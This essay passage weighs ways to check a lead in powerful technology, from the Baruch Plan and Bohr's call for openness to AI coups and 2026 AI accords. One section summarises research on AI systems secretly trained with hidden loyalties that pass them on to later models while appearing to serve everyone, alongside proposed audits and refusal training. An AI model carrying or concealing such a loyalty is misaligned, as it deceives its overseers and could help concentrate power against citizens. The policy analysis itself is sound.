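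Whichever side moved first had to trust the other to do its part. Suppose a completed deal was worth 3 to the Soviet Union, refusing it was worth 0, and opening up while the Americans kept their bombs was worth −1. The Soviets should then have accepted if they thought the Americans were more than 25 per cent likely to give up their bombs. But the Soviets could also refuse and build their own bomb. If that was worth 2, they should have accepted only if they thought the chance was above 75 per cent. If the Americans had moved first, the Soviets would have needed less trust, but the Americans would have needed more.

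Smaller steps might have helped. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs when the uranium survey began. It would have given up little, because it would still have had its plants and experience. But the commission never began negotiating a schedule. Wu concludes that American officials had designed a technically sound system without giving much thought to what the Soviet Union could accept.

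Baruch's demand to remove the veto made agreement even harder. The United States had supported the veto when countries were drafting the UN Charter, because it didn't want anyone to order American forces into action without its consent. The Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations, and without the veto a hostile majority could vote to punish it. The rule would have applied to the United States too, but until the Americans gave up their bombs, nobody could have enforced a punishment against them.

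On 31 December 1946 the commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on the American plan. Ten of the commission's 12 members voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviets could veto the plan in the Council, so the talks made no progress, and the United Nations suspended them in November 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test.

The order of the steps was enough to prevent agreement, but the talks might have failed even with a better one. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his archive, shows that he approved a vague promise of international control in November 1946, after Americans criticised the Soviet position for lacking one. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin wouldn't have given up building his own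 bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International control of powerful technology* that radical plans for control can win broad support, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* points out that there is no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

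Shared control probably has its best chance before any country has a lead. At that point each country risks coming second, so by sharing control it gives up only a chance of a monopoly. A country that is already far ahead would have to give up the monopoly itself, and its rivals have little of equal value to offer in return.

### An open world

In 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project while there was still time to agree on control. They refused, and that September they agreed in writing to make sure Bohr didn't leak anything to the Russians. In 1950 he published an open letter to the United Nations calling for an open world, where every country would have free access to information about the others. He reasoned that countries fear what others might be building in secret, so control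 without openness would never make them feel safe.

Bohr also thought openness would make democracies stronger. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) quotes him as saying that "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness". By this he meant that a democracy gains more from its own openness than its enemies do. Kantrowitz, an engineer who had run a research laboratory for a defence contractor, tried to explain why in the essay.

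His explanation is about how projects correct mistakes. People can fix an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important, but some errors are "cherished", meaning that powerful people have staked money or prestige on them. In open science, an outsider can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal. In a secret project, only insiders know enough to object, and their careers depend on the people who made the mistake. The dispute then becomes political, and whoever has more power wins. Secrecy also hides waste and lawbreaking, which spread when others see people get away with them.

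Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well for a short time. The organisations the United States created at the start of the Second World War recruited people who were used to open science and wouldn't tolerate the abuse of secrecy. He thought the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old and well-developed system of secrecy. He also saw nothing wrong with hiding the positions of submarines.

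Kantrowitz's best evidence comes from cryptography. The head of the NSA had objected to open research on codes, partly because a handful of mathematicians with no access to secrets might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that the agency was in effect admitting that a small open group could find things that large secret organisations in those countries had missed. If so, such a group could presumably also find things that the NSA had missed.

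But the history of cryptography also counts against Kantrowitz. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis for about 16 years before anyone published it, so a secret organisation can stay ahead of open research for a long time. The NSA had existed for more than two decades by then, and secrecy hadn't obviously ruined it. Kantrowitz gives few other cases, and he admits that researchers like him have a strong bias towards openness because publishing advances their careers. He seems right that secrecy does damage, as with the British navy's secret submarine detector, whose limits nobody could discuss, but he doesn't show that the damage always grows until it outweighs the benefits.

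The more serious reply is that openness also helps attackers. Bohr and Kantrowitz were thinking mainly of rivalry between states, in which each side already has skilled scientists. A published method for making a pathogen more contagious would also reach people who could never have worked it out themselves, and strong democratic institutions would do little to offset the harm if one of those people used it.

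Kantrowitz's own proposal avoids part of this problem. He wanted the government to pay for open research that was separate from its secret programmes. For President Reagan's planned missile defence, outside scientists would have studied how an enemy might fool the system with decoys. They would have had no secrets to reveal, but the public could have used their work to judge whether the system was worth building. Similarly, a government could publish its rules for using a capability, how many times it has used it, and what it cost, without publishing the method.

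This kind of openness can restrain a government that needs public support, even if its lead is large, but it does much less against one that doesn't care what the public thinks. Publishing the method can end a lead based on secrecy, such as a stock of software flaws, but does little to end one based on factories or computing power, because rivals would still have to build those.

### More than one holder

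A middle course is to give the capability to a few other parties at the same time, such as allies, rival agencies within the government, or outside bodies like a safety institute. Each might notice abuse and object to it, or start building a defence.

Britain briefly had this role with the atomic bomb. In a secret 1943 agreement, Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented to bombing Japan in July 1945, so the promise didn't restrain anyone in practice. The two leaders had also agreed to full collaboration after the war. But in April 1946, as Wu describes, Truman told the British that the agreement covered only basic scientific information, and Congress soon made it illegal to give them more. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952.

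If an ally depends on the leader for access to the capability, the leader can cut it off as soon as the ally becomes inconvenient. An ally with its own copy that it can use without permission is a stronger check on the leader, but it is also one more government that might abuse the capability.

Every additional holder is also another possible source of leaks. Suppose each outside holder has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a serious abuse and a 3 per cent chance of leaking the secret in a year, all independently:

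| Outside holders | Chance that at least one detects the abuse | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 88% | 9% |
| 5 | 97% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 26% |

With these invented numbers, the first three holders provide most of the protection, and going from five to ten adds almost no protection but makes leaks more likely. Real holders aren't independent, though. Three allied intelligence services may all benefit from the same spying and stay silent together, so one body with different interests would probably provide more protection than several similar ones.

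*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bomb, wouldn't keep an AI project's key ideas from leaking to its rivals. If he is right, refusing to share those ideas with a watchdog for fear of leaks protects less than it seems to, because the most capable rivals may learn them anyway.

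Reviewers who detect an abuse may lack the power to stop it. The agencies that review software flaws in the United States can outvote the NSA, which gives them some power to act on what they learn. A foreign safety institute that found its host government attacking other countries might only be able to resign or tell the press.

### Limits at home

A government that wants to exploit a lead needs people to carry out its orders. In 1948, assembling one atomic bomb took a crew of 39. If each of them had an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing an outrageous order, the chance of at least one refusal would have been 86 per cent. If the job had needed only five people, it would have been 23 per cent. Soldiers don't decide independently, and one refusal might not stop an attack, but a leader who needs fewer people is less likely to face a refusal.

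Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could replace them.

They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly build an AI workforce that obeys only him, for instance by putting loyal systems into the army and the civil service. Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve him while they appear to serve everyone, and those systems might then help build the next generation with the same hidden loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

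Exclusive access to advanced AI can create a first-mover advantage within a country as well as between countries. If AI begins to automate AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead while keeping its best systems for internal use. A few senior people could then set a huge number of copies to work on taking power, and courts, journalists and opposition parties would have no comparable systems to help them notice or resist. A government that kept an AI system secret to protect the country from foreign rivals would therefore expose its own citizens to the same danger.

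Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI developers train their systems to refuse to help anyone stage a coup. Outsiders would audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and strong security would stop anyone, including senior staff, from tampering with them. Developers would share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, such as different branches of government. Governments would set rules on how officials may use AI, buy it from more than one company, and require military AI to obey the law.

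One objection is that the danger is still remote. AI systems can't yet replace an army, and armed forces may be slow to let them try. Another is that exclusive access may not last, since the best openly available models have recently been only four to seven months behind on hacking tests. But a few months might be enough for a coup, and the gap could widen if AI speeds up AI research. Even if a coup is unlikely, the risk may be high enough to justify precautions that are fairly easy to take.

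It is harder to see who would enforce the safeguards. A president who wants to misuse AI could repeal the rules, appoint loyal auditors, or order a company to supply a version that doesn't refuse. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic cut off foreign users immediately, without giving specific reasons, which suggests that a company would struggle to resist such an order. The safeguards therefore have to be in place before the government gains its lead, while courts and legislators can still defend them. They would also protect a country's own citizens better than foreigners, because a law against coups doesn't forbid spying on another country.

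### The pledges and talks of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice if a company gave one customer more dangerous abilities than it gave others. But the pledges cover only these two companies, and either could drop its pledge. Once an agency runs a model on its own classified computers, an evaluator at the company may not see how the agency uses it. It is unclear how far the companies had carried out the pledges by December.

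On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company agreed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a standard testing method, so the companies can choose their own.

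The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. So more than two months after the signing, the companies were still setting up the main checks. In October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

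All four layers of the accord apply to companies. They could reduce the chance that a model breaks into a computer by accident, but they don't limit a government that deliberately uses the same model to break in.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in late September, along with a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In doing so, they did not promise to limit what they build or to let anyone inspect it. Their next exchange was due by November, and it is unclear whether it took place. The channel could be useful because a government that can quickly explain an accident is less likely to provoke a hurried attack, but it would do little about a lead that one side was deliberately hiding.

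None of these arrangements goes as far as the 1946 plan, which would have given an international body control of the technology. But they were much easier to agree on because nobody had to give up an advantage.

### Whom should a discoverer tell?

A discoverer can't create a treaty or rewrite a country's laws, but can decide who learns of a discovery and in what order.

Telling the public is the only choice certain to end a monopoly of knowledge, and nobody can undo it. It makes most sense when defenders can act faster than attackers, or when a government is already exploiting the discovery and people need to know that they are exposed. A discoverer can also follow Kantrowitz's distinction and reveal that a danger exists, or that an agency is using it, without revealing the method. This may keep the method secret for only a couple of weeks, as Dan Kaminsky found with the flaw in the internet's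 directory.

Telling defenders is usually better if they can repair the weakness. The discoverer should choose groups that can fix it and have little reason to exploit it, preferably not all from one country, since a single government could then pressure all of them. A few such groups are enough to make it hard for any one of them to misuse the secret unnoticed. After that, adding another group is worth the extra risk of a leak only if it can repair something the others can't.

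Telling a government may be necessary when only a government can organise the defence, and sometimes the law requires it, as China's rules on software flaws do. But the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a discoverer shouldn't expect the government to give up the capability later. A discoverer has the most influence before handing anything over, so that is the time to set a publication date, tell the companies that can fix the problem, and choose an agency that only defends computers rather than one that also attacks them. The government may break any promise it makes, as Truman did with the British, but the companies will still know about the problem and be able to fix it.

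For a weapon that nobody can defend against, all three choices are bad. Publishing would spread the weapon, there are no defenders to tell, and a government that was told about it might build it. Silence then seems best, unless the discoverer has strong evidence that someone more dangerous is about to make the same discovery. Leo Szilard thought he was in that position in 1939, though Germany never came as close to a bomb as he feared.
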